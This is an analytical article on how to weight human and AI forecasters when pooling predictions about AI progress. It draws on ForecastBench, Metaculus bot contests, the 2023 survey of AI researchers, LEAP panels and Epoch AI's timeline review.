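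On that last question the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, the reverse of 2022. A weight that penalized superforecasters for underestimating progress on MATH and MMLU would have reduced the influence of the group whose forecast was probably more accurate. Track-record weights rely on past errors recurring, but people change their views after a miss, and the ones who missed by most may change the most.

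The institute says it looks forward to identifying the most accurate forecasters on questions like the coding benchmark and seeing what they believe about other topics. LEAP is well suited to this because the same people answer every month, but it will need many questions that don't all depend on how fast the leading models improve.

### Which past questions count

An analyst who wants weights for AI has three imperfect sources of evidence: many political questions, few AI questions, and no resolved questions about AGI. One rough way to combine the first two is to count each political question as a fraction f of an AI question:

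expected lead = (AI lead × AI questions + f × other lead × other questions) / (AI questions + f × other questions + k)

Leads and k are defined in the section on track records. Suppose Iris has a lead of 0.06 on 200 political questions and no AI record, while Tess has a lead of 0.08 on 20 AI questions and no other record. With k = 50, Tess's expected lead on AI questions is 0.023. Iris's depends on f, the fraction of an AI question that each political question counts for. If f is 1, Iris's expected lead is 0.048, about twice Tess's. If f is 0.1, it is 0.017 and Tess is ahead. The two are level when f is about 0.15.

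The whole ranking thus depends on f, which nobody has measured well. The 2022 tournament suggests that f is above zero, since superforecasters did far better than the public, and below one, since they trailed the experts on all four AI questions. An analyst with enough data on people with records in both areas could estimate f by checking how well their lead on political questions predicts their lead on AI questions.

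A single f would still be too crude, because AI questions are a mixed group. Metaculus's 64 AI questions covered laws, export bans, and companies' strategies and funding, as well as what AI systems could do. A record on elections probably says a lot about someone's forecast of an export ban and much less about their forecast of a benchmark score. The choice of questions matters even within AI. An earlier analysis of a small subset of the questions gave the Community Prediction a Brier score of 0.237, which its author called near chance. On all 64, the lead over always answering 50% was about three times as large. Metaculus considers it an open problem which past questions are best for judging a forecaster.

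Good calibration across many subjects doesn't guarantee good calibration on AI questions either. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reported on an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

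Benchmarks look like the most relevant past questions, but AI may do worse on real work than on tests. Naam compares his extrapolated estimate of 26.7 hours with data on AI use for real research work inside two companies. OpenAI's central estimate of its 80% horizon was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and Google's was about 9 minutes. The ratio is uncertain because the companies' internal data were collected in another way. But METR reports that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that its own tasks are cleaner than most paid work. Someone who forecast every benchmark correctly could still be wrong about when AI will do most jobs if they assumed that the gap between tests and work would close quickly.

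Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that leading ones often saturate within two years of release, and that some test questions leak into training data. A forecaster's record on MATH and MMLU is weak evidence of how well they will predict results on the next kind of test. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that change every month, private question sets, and forecasting tournaments about milestones on the way to AGI. Records on such milestones would be a better basis for weights, provided the milestones include practical outcomes such as hiring, revenue and the share of research that AI does unaided.

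The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and they include some of these. Participants forecast US spending on computer research, the share of the economy that comes from software, and how many people in rich countries work or look for work. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and domain experts 9%. If he does, Bayes' rule will multiply the experts' weight relative to the superforecasters' by nine, but with AGI already here, the weights would no longer be of much use. If he doesn't, the superforecasters' relative weight will rise by a factor of only 99/91, or about 1.09, which is hardly worth adjusting for.

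## Adding AI models to the pool of forecasters

The forecasters in the studies so far were people with limited time, whereas an AI model can answer every open question on a forecasting site every morning. Forecasting bots usually consist of a model such as ChatGPT or Claude and a program that makes it search for news, consider the question several times and combine the answers. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a bot for the chance that colds in the US will halve by 2040. The bot took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources.

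A bot that updates its forecasts every day would be among the most dedicated forecasters on the site by any measure of effort. But frequent revision is a sign of skill in people partly because it takes time, which keen and able people are more willing to spend. Bad bots can revise as easily as good ones. Rules that reward fresh forecasts would also give bots a lot of influence. If 100 people have answered a question and 20 bots re-enter their forecasts each morning, the bots would be 17% of the forecasters but hold about 65% of the weight under Metaculus's recency weighting. Anyone who admits bots to a pool therefore needs to weight them by accuracy and by how much they add to the other forecasts.

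### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions" from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Each market question comes with the platform's price or crowd forecast from ten days before the forecasts are due.

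*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that equally accurate forecasters would often show a similar gap by chance. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were about 0.15. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events.

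The scores use a scale called the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Always answering 50% earns 50 points, and perfect forecasts earn 100. For market questions, the institute also adjusts for difficulty by comparing each forecast's Brier score with that of the market price on the day the forecast was due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) used this rule to calculate the score a forecaster would get by submitting the price they were shown. The table gives the scores on market questions as of 11 August 2026.

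| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| The institute's own test models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, not shown the price | 51.5 |

The institute's test models did little better than someone who always says 50% when they weren't given the price. They improved greatly when they were given it, but still did worse than the price alone. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for running so many tests, which is needed because a few entries will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price when tested alone. Dominus argues that these two deserve a separate test because other people had named them beforehand. That is fair for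 the superforecasters, but less so for Cassi's system, which the institute named because it was at the top of the same leaderboard.

### The age of the human scores

The superforecasters in this comparison answered the questions only once, in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving models with a fixed human baseline. It adds that the superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although the Good Judgment Project had found that teams do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also warns that its comparison becomes less reliable over time.

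The sample is also small. Dominus counts 39 superforecasters and 57 resolved market questions. The AI entries answered none of those questions, so the benchmark can compare AI systems with superforecasters only by how much each group improved on the market price. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, an AI system needs more skill to achieve the same improvement.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) also supports the complaint about working alone. It compares a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater with the same superforecasters. The superforecasters' median scored best after extremizing with an exponent of 1.72. An exponent that high suggests that they held separate pieces of evidence that a discussion could have combined. Even after that adjustment, the Bridgewater system scored slightly better.

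The design favors people in another respect. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* noted that it compared a single model with a crowd's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than the individual forecasts. This matters less for Cassi's system, which already combines several models.

Published scores from different dates are also hard to compare. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that the superforecasters led the best AI entry on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 in April 2026. By August their score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus attributes the fall to the scale, which shifts as new questions resolve. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, which would at least update the human data.

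### Bots against paid professionals

Metaculus compares bots with people on new questions each season. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered the same 99 questions as ten professional forecasters whom Metaculus had chosen for their records. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes, without seeing the professionals' answers. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their scores on other questions and compared their combined forecast with the professionals'.

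For an event that happens, the head-to-head score is

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of −20 means the bots gave the event a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, for example 57% instead of 70%. A score of −1.25 means the bots' probability was about 1% lower.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
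| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) gives the spring result a 95% range of −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have had a small lead. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports an even smaller gap in the summer, which could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The best individual forecasters were still human, but only four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring.

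These contests avoid the main faults that Good Judgment found in ForecastBench, because the human forecasts are new and the professionals can talk to one another. In July, Good Judgment quoted Metaculus as saying that professionals had won every contest by a large margin, but the spring and summer results have made that statement out of date. The questions resolve within months, so the contests are weak evidence about forecasts for 2040.

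Bots also compete with the public in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions. A bot from Preseen came third in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, calls these results closer to an exhibition than a strict comparison.

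Bots are improving so rapidly that weights based on their track records can quickly go out of date. An analyst who weighted bots by their mid-2025 results would have given them almost no weight, although they nearly matched professionals by the following spring. Metaculus also lets bot makers change the model behind a bot during a season, so a bot's long record may include results from models it no longer uses. Recent results should therefore get more weight for bots than for people.

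### Many bots, few opinions

If n forecasters have errors with the same variance, and every pair of errors has correlation r, their average has this error variance:

variance of the average = variance of one × (r + (1 − r) / n)

As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero but r remains. The table shows how many independent forecasters would do as well as a group of bots.

| Number of bots | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
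|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 274 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.6, 274 bots are worth fewer than two independent forecasters, and the last 264 add almost nothing.

The correlation is probably high, because bots often rely on the same few models, which learned from much of the same text. In Metaculus's spring survey of bot makers, the ten highest-scoring respondents from outside the company all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Many bots also get their news from the same search services.

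Bots may also copy people's forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Manifold question on whether AI would win at least bronze at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023, so a model could have found the market's probability in its training data or through a search. In ForecastBench, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Similar forecasts don't prove copying, because two good forecasters should often agree, but a bot that repeats the market price adds nothing to a pool that already includes it.

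Averaging repeated runs of one system improves its forecasts, but the gains shrink quickly. In Alur and colleagues' tests, a single run had an average Brier score of 0.1182, and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140. If the remaining gain shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of runs, the mean of infinitely many runs would score about 0.1135, so ten runs capture nine tenths of the possible gain.

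The pattern is similar when different bots are combined. In Metaculus's spring contest, the best bot scored −4.5 against the professionals, teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, and larger teams did worse. In the summer contest, all 274 bots together scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the best ten. Correlation between bots can explain why the improvement stopped so early, but not why the scores got worse. The scores probably fell because the bots added later were less accurate.

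Giving every person and bot equal weight can cancel the benefit of combining them. Suppose 100 people and 274 bots are equally accurate as individuals, each with an error variance of 1. The correlation between errors is 0.3 for two people, 0.6 for two bots, and 0 for a person and a bot. The people's average then has an error variance of 0.31 and the bots' average 0.60. Equal weighting gives the bots 73% of the total weight and produces a variance of 0.34, which is worse than the people's average alone. The best weight for the bots is 34%, which reduces the variance to 0.20. If each bot's error variance were half a person's, the best weight would be about 50%. If the bots had copied the people, the two groups' errors would be correlated and the best weight for the bots would be lower.

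Copying also makes a pool slow to react. Suppose 20 people say 30%, and 80 bots submit whatever average the site showed the day before. News arrives and all the people move to 60%. The average rises only to 36% on the first day and is still below 45% on the third. The bots look active because they update every day, but they delay the average's response to the news.

### Combining a model with a market price

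A model can improve a pool even if it is less accurate than the other forecasts, as long as it makes different mistakes. Alur and colleagues tested this on 322 prediction markets about politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025. They took forecasts at five dates in each market, 1,610 in total, and looked for the best weighted average of their AI system's forecast and the market price.

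| Forecast | 1,610 forecasts on busy markets | 76 ForecastBench market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| AI system | 0.126 | 0.075 |
| Weighted average | 0.106 | 0.079 |
| Weight on the AI system | 33% | 87% |

On the busy markets, the system scored worse than the price, but the weighted average of the two beat both. If the price were 40% and the system's forecast were 25%, this average would be 35%. The best weight for the system is uncertain but probably above zero, with a 95% range of 12% to 47%.

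On the ForecastBench questions, the weighted average beat the market price but not the system alone. The system had probably already used the price, since it scored 0.075 when shown the price and 0.085 otherwise. Adding the price again would count it twice. An analyst combining a model with a market should therefore keep the price out of the model's instructions and searches.

The events in this test had already happened, so a search could reveal the outcome by accident. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information. When they removed every forecast their checker had flagged, the score changed by less than 1%. In a live test on 64 markets, the system was also about as accurate as market prices, but the test was too small to show a difference.

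### Rules for counting bots

Metaculus leaves bots out of its aggregates by default, although a question's settings can include them. This prevents anyone from shifting the Community Prediction by running many copies of a program, and it keeps a human benchmark for evaluating the bots. It also discards information that only the bots have. Excluding bots does not fully exclude AI, since top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis, according to de Neufville.

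One compromise is to publish each group's forecasts separately. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists the probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies, along with the AI systems' explanations. Readers can see how far the groups disagree and choose their own weights. Good Judgment favors combining superforecasters with AI in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

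Someone who needs a single number can combine a few of the best bots, chosen by their scores on earlier questions, into one forecast. That forecast then gets a single weight against the human pool, set from recent resolved questions, so a hundred new copies of a bot would have no more influence than one. Language models tend to hedge towards 50%, and Alur and colleagues found that extremizing their system's forecasts (moving them away from 50%) with an exponent of about 1.73 improved them. As with any mixed pool, it makes sense to extremize the bots' forecast separately, before adding it to the human pool.

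### Bots forecasting AI

AI models' ability to match superforecasters on general questions is less reassuring when the questions are about AI, because superforecasters did worse than specialists on those in the 2022 tournament. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One miss that Alexander lists is from the summer of 2026, when they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous mathematics problems, that year. A single miss is weak evidence of bias, since 5% events should happen one time in twenty, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest one. Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is a problem.

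Bots' instructions may contribute to the bias. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is sensible for most political questions, but it pushes forecasts of a fast-moving technology towards too little change. The bot that Alexander asked about colds gave a 7% chance and described the goal as extraordinarily hard to reach "without transformative AI acceleration". A forecast for 2040 that sets such acceleration aside isn't independent evidence of whether it will happen.

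Models' training data also ends months before anyone uses them, so they may have little information about the latest AI systems unless they search. On Alur and colleagues' 64 live markets, which covered politics and economics as well as technology, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is worse than always answering 50%. A bot that updates daily without good search would keep basing its forecasts on outdated information about AI progress.

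Many questions about AI are conditional, such as when AGI will arrive if it arrives this century. According to Alexander, tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Long-range policy questions are another weak point, because so few have resolved. When Alexander asked two bots for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow AI, enforced by monitoring data centers, they gave 1% and 2.2%. Alexander did not take these low figures as a reason to give up on such a treaty, because bots have proved themselves on very different questions. The bots' agreement adds little reassurance, because they may have used the same evidence and made the same mistake.

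Until bots have a track record on AI questions, a weight based on their general accuracy is probably too high for those questions. Analysts could build this record by saving each bot's forecasts of benchmark scores, company revenues and research milestones, with the date and the model used, and comparing them with specialists' forecasts and a simple trend line.

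## How the choices move AI timeline estimates

The most quoted dates for advanced AI come from a one-time survey of AI researchers, LEAP's monthly surveys of its panelists, and Metaculus, where anyone can forecast. Their median dates range from 2030 to the 2050s. The spread comes partly from who answered and partly from what the organizers asked and how they combined the answers.

### The survey of AI researchers

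Grace's team ran its largest survey of AI researchers in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 15% response rate among the 18,459 working email addresses the team had found. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot in which the team offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money replied more often, so the team then offered it to everyone.

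For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half saw fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated the number of years, while the rest saw fixed years and estimated the probabilities. Some answered about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and others about "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Adamczewski (2024) reanalyzed the data and published the median answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

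| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

The median person who named years gave HLMI an even chance within 20 years, compared with 40 years for the median person who named probabilities. Because the team assigned the formats at random, the difference must come almost entirely from the format. The gap is even larger for full automation. People who named years gave it a 50% chance within 70 years, while people who named probabilities gave it only a 10% chance within 50.

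Many respondents also answered carelessly. About 200 gave probabilities that fell as the years went by, which is impossible, so the team discarded those answers.

### From three answers to one date

To combine the two formats, Grace's team fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, which gave a probability for every year. The gamma distribution is a lopsided curve with one setting for its shape and one for its scale. Suppose someone gives the median HLMI answers of 5, 20 and 50 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. A gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% after about 53 years, so it fits the third well.

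A curve with only two parameters can't always match three points. Adamczewski shows one respondent who put the 90% point 150 years away, but whose fitted curve gives a probability of 99.98% by then. Using curves that pass exactly through all three points barely changes the combined result, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The team then averaged the curves year by year. The average for people who named years reaches 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the average for people who named probabilities reaches it after 34 years, in 2057. All the curves together reach 50% in 2047, the date most people quote. Using only one format would have moved that date seven years earlier or ten years later.

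The averaging method matters less. Averaging probabilities puts the 50% date for HLMI a few years earlier than taking medians does, because a minority of researchers with very short timelines raises the mean. Among people who named probabilities, the mean chance was 34.7% within 20 years and 54.6% within 40, so it passes 50% after about 35 years. The median chance reaches 50% after 40. Among people who named years, the average of the curves reaches 50% after 17 years, and the median answer was 20.

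Other pooling rules fail on these data:

- Averaging the years themselves gives absurd results. Some people wrote "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years. The mean answer for an even chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, and three such entries among some 390 people would be enough to produce it.
- The geometric mean of odds breaks down because many people's curves are practically at 0 or 1 in any given year. Adamczewski tried replacing extreme values with milder ones and found that the result depends heavily on the cutoff. With everything below 10% raised to 10% and everything above 90% lowered to 90%, it roughly matches the arithmetic mean.

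A single date hides how widely the researchers disagree. When respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for the number of years, the middle 70% of answers for an even chance of HLMI ranged from 7 to 50 years. Yet when the team asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, only 10% said "a lot".

### Every task or every occupation

The combined date for full automation of labor is 2116, 69 years after the date for HLMI. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace's team calls the gap surprising and can't fully explain it. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The full automation question followed several about when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a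 request to name one of the last jobs machines would take over. Thinking about jobs such as surgeon or priest may make full automation feel further away than thinking about "tasks" does.

Readers also misunderstand the 69-year difference. Both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so deployment can't explain the difference unless the respondents ignored the instruction. But Sarma and colleagues write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability.

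Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of one question and pools them with equal weight. Using medians, this gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Whether to merge the questions is a judgment call, but leaving them separate lets people choose the one they like. Adamczewski looked at 20 papers that cite the survey and found that seven quoted at least one of its dates for human-level AI. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the later date.

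### Researchers who had thought more

Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI might arrive. The paper breaks down HLMI dates by other traits but not by this one, so it doesn't show how giving these people more weight would change the estimate. Years in the field and number of citations made no significant difference, so weighting senior researchers more heavily would hardly move the date. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others.

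The paper reports how good or bad people who had thought more expected HLMI to be, but its figures conflict. According to one table, 71% of those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts gave extremely bad outcomes a chance above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Another table gives both groups a median of 5%, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. Grace's team adds that people may think a lot about AI because it already worries them, so even a clear difference would not show that thinking about AI changes people's views.

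### How quickly the researchers' date ages

In earlier rounds of the same survey, the estimated year by which HLMI had an even chance of arriving was 2061 (in 2016) and 2060 (in 2022). The estimate then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, over 14 months that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey added four venues, but respondents from the two original venues gave almost the same HLMI date as the rest, so the added venues do not explain the change.

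Forecasts of nearer milestones moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and the predicted dates for those tasks came forward by one year on average. The HLMI date moved by 13 years over the same period, so it probably depends more on a general impression of the field than on a count of what remains to be done.

Sarma and colleagues still quoted 2047 in early 2026, more than two years after the survey. The researchers surveyed expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a famous open problem in mathematics, so they expected the mathematical result no earlier than 2043. They made these forecasts nine months before Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so their dates for mathematics don't reflect even that early progress.

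### LEAP's dates

LEAP panelists put in more effort. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained their answers in writing. Most of the panel's superforecasters qualified through the original Good Judgment tournament, and the rest through high accuracy on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

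LEAP's spring 2026 AGI dates (2050 for the median expert, 2047 for the median superforecaster) are conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median probability of that is 80% in both groups.

These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. To compare them with dates from other sources, multiply each of the experts' conditional probabilities by 0.8:

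| Year | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Interpolating between the last two rows, with either a straight line or a bell curve, puts the experts' overall median at about 2057. This is approximate because it combines the median answers to two questions. The correct calculation would combine each person's two answers before pooling, since people who are more confident that AGI will come probably also expect it sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey gives no quartiles for superforecasters. If the superforecasters' curve has the same shape as the experts' but starts three years earlier, their overall median is about 2054.

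The summary also defines AGI in two ways. Its main text compares AI with the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote compares it with "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a harder test.

LEAP has no earlier AGI date for comparison, but it has repeated a question from its first survey about how much AI will matter by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities across a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. In the nine months between the surveys, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowered it by that much. A group's average can therefore change slowly even when many of its members revise their forecasts in opposite directions.

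### A vote share is not a probability

As the first section mentioned, the institute initially published some expected vote shares as probabilities. They came from a question that described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prizewinning novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and outcompetes any software engineer. Panelists estimated what share of the panel would pick each scenario as the closest match in December 2030. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow.

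In November 2025 readers raised two objections. The first was that the closest match may still be a poor one. A panelist in 2030 might pick the rapid scenario even though AI has cured no diseases and won no literary prizes, because the other two fit even worse. The second was that an expected share of votes is not a probability. Suppose Uma is certain that 30% of panelists will pick the rapid scenario and the rest will pick the moderate one. Victor thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will pick rapid and a 70% chance that nobody will. Both answer 30%, but Uma thinks rapid has no chance of winning the vote, while Victor thinks it has a 30% chance.

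Someone who mistakenly read 23% as the chance of something close to AGI by 2030 would have placed the 20% point of the experts' curve before 2030, but their answers to the AGI question place it in 2039. The AGI question avoids this problem because it is about the probability of a single event, that more than half the panel will agree. But the resulting dates are still for the panel's agreement, which may come some years after the technology.

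### Metaculus since 2020

Metaculus opened the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* on 23 August 2020. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus forecasts of AGI moved from 50 years away to five years away, counted from 2025. Epoch AI recorded the question's median in October 2022, Metaculus pages from December 2024 and February 2025 show two later values, and Longterm Wiki kept copies from early 2026.

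| Date of the forecast | Median | Middle 50% | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2039 | | 314 |
| December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | 1,437 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 1,499 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | | about 1,800 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | | about 1,800 |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | about 1,900 |

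The Metaculus date moved about nine years earlier between late 2022 and early 2025. It then shifted later by three years and then earlier by more than two, which left it seven months later than in February 2025. Anyone who quoted it in February 2026 and again that summer would have reported two quite different dates from nearly the same crowd.

Part of that movement may come from recency weighting, which lets a hundred newcomers or a hundred active regulars move the median by years. The LEAP median isn't affected this way because each panelist counts once per survey.

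Metaculus also has a question about a "weakly general" AI system. The Decoder describes its tests, which include solving the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. At the time of that article, the crowd expected such a system in January 2026, compared with October 2042 about a year earlier. By the middle of 2026, the question was still open and Metaculus showed a median of September 2027. A good median forecast should turn out too early half the time, so one missed date proves little, but it does show that a 16-year shift within a single year can overshoot.

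### Epoch AI's weights

In a review of published timelines from early 2023, Epoch AI asked its staff how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated about when transformative or general AI would arrive. It scaled each staff member's answers to add up to 1, then averaged them across the team.

| Source | Median year | Chance by 2050 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 2043 | 60% | 0.40 |
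| Metaculus crowd | 2039 | 63% | 0.23 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2040 | 60% | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2060 | 44% | 0.12 |
| AI researchers, 2022 survey | 2059 | 40% | 0.08 |
| Weighted pool | 2045 | 57% | |

Samotsvety's forecast came from eight of its members. Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, had written a series of essays about AI timelines. Epoch AI pooled the five curves with a weighted geometric mean of odds.

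Epoch AI's staff gave a small team of dedicated forecasters five times the weight of 738 researchers, but the weights made little difference. With equal weights, the same rule for combining forecasts gives a 53% chance by 2050 instead of 57%. Interpolating between the 2030 and 2050 figures puts the median at about 2048 with equal weights and 2046 with Epoch AI's. The three sources with most of the weight already agreed to within four years.

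Weights matter more when the forecasts differ more. Epoch AI also combined five formal models of AI progress, giving half the weight to one by Cotra. Cotra's model uses comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate when the computing power needed for advanced AI will become affordable, and its median is 2052. Three of the other models have medians after 2100. The weighted pool reaches a 50% chance in 2089, while an equal-weight average gives only a 44% chance by 2100.

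These weights are opinions about forecasters' skill, since no AGI question has resolved. Staff members who expected AGI around 2040 may have put more trust in forecasters who agreed with them. Epoch AI warns against reading the numbers too literally.

The choice of pooling rule made little difference to Samotsvety's combined forecast. Atkinson, one of the review's writers, fitted a curve to each of the eight forecasts and pooled them by the geometric mean of odds. The results, with a median of 2043, were close to the team's own.

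### What each group counts as AGI

A group that forecasts an easier milestone will seem to expect faster progress, and readers can mistake this for better or worse judgment.

| Source | What must happen | Includes physical work? | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assembles a model car and meets other tests | Yes | None |
| LEAP | Most panelists agree that a commercial system beats 90th-percentile professionals on 90% of tasks | No | Five times human cost |
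| Researcher survey, HLMI | Machines can do every task better than workers | Yes | Cheaper than workers |
| Researcher survey, full automation | Machines can do every occupation better than workers | Yes | Cheaper than workers |
| Samotsvety | A system passes an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts | No | None |

These differences can make a gap between groups look smaller as well as larger. HLMI is in most ways harder than LEAP's AGI, because it covers physical work and must be cheaper than people, so a consistent forecaster should expect it later. Yet the researchers' date for HLMI is 2047, ten years before the LEAP experts' overall median for the easier milestone. The gap would probably be wider if the definitions were identical. On the other hand, LEAP requires a commercial product and a majority of the panel, while the researchers estimated only when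 HLMI would be feasible, assuming no major disruption to science.

The researchers and the junior AI professionals whom Epoch AI described were answering different questions, though both used the term HLMI. Half of the junior professionals expected HLMI by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which excludes physical work such as plumbing and surgery and sets no limit on cost. Some of the 17-year gap between the two groups' forecasts therefore comes from the definition.

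Definitions explain only part of the disagreement about timelines. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, working in the same organization with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### The date under different weights

We can see how much the choice of forecasters matters by pooling predictions from the Metaculus crowd in mid-2026, the researchers from 2023 and LEAP's superforecasters. The calculation averages their probabilities for each year and draws straight lines between the published points. It assumes the Metaculus curve, which reaches 75% in October 2036, is at about 80% by 2040 and somewhat below 90% by 2050. It uses the estimated superforecaster curve, which includes the 20% chance of no AGI this century.

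In 2041 the Metaculus curve is at about 81%, the researchers' at 39% and the superforecasters' at 29%. Their average is 50%, so 2041 is the pooled median. The last column uses the researchers' answers about occupations instead of their answers about tasks.

| Who counts | Median, using HLMI | Difference from equal weights | Median, using full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups, equal weights | 2041 | | about 2050 |
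| Dedicated forecasters only (superforecasters) | 2054 | 13 years later | 2054 |
| Researchers only | 2047 | 6 years later | 2116 |
| Crowd only (Metaculus) | 2030 | 11 years earlier | 2030 |

"Equal weights" can also mean one vote per person. With about 1,900 Metaculus forecasters, 1,714 researchers who answered the HLMI question and 60 superforecasters, the median is about 2036. The superforecasters have less than 2% of the weight, so they hardly affect the result.

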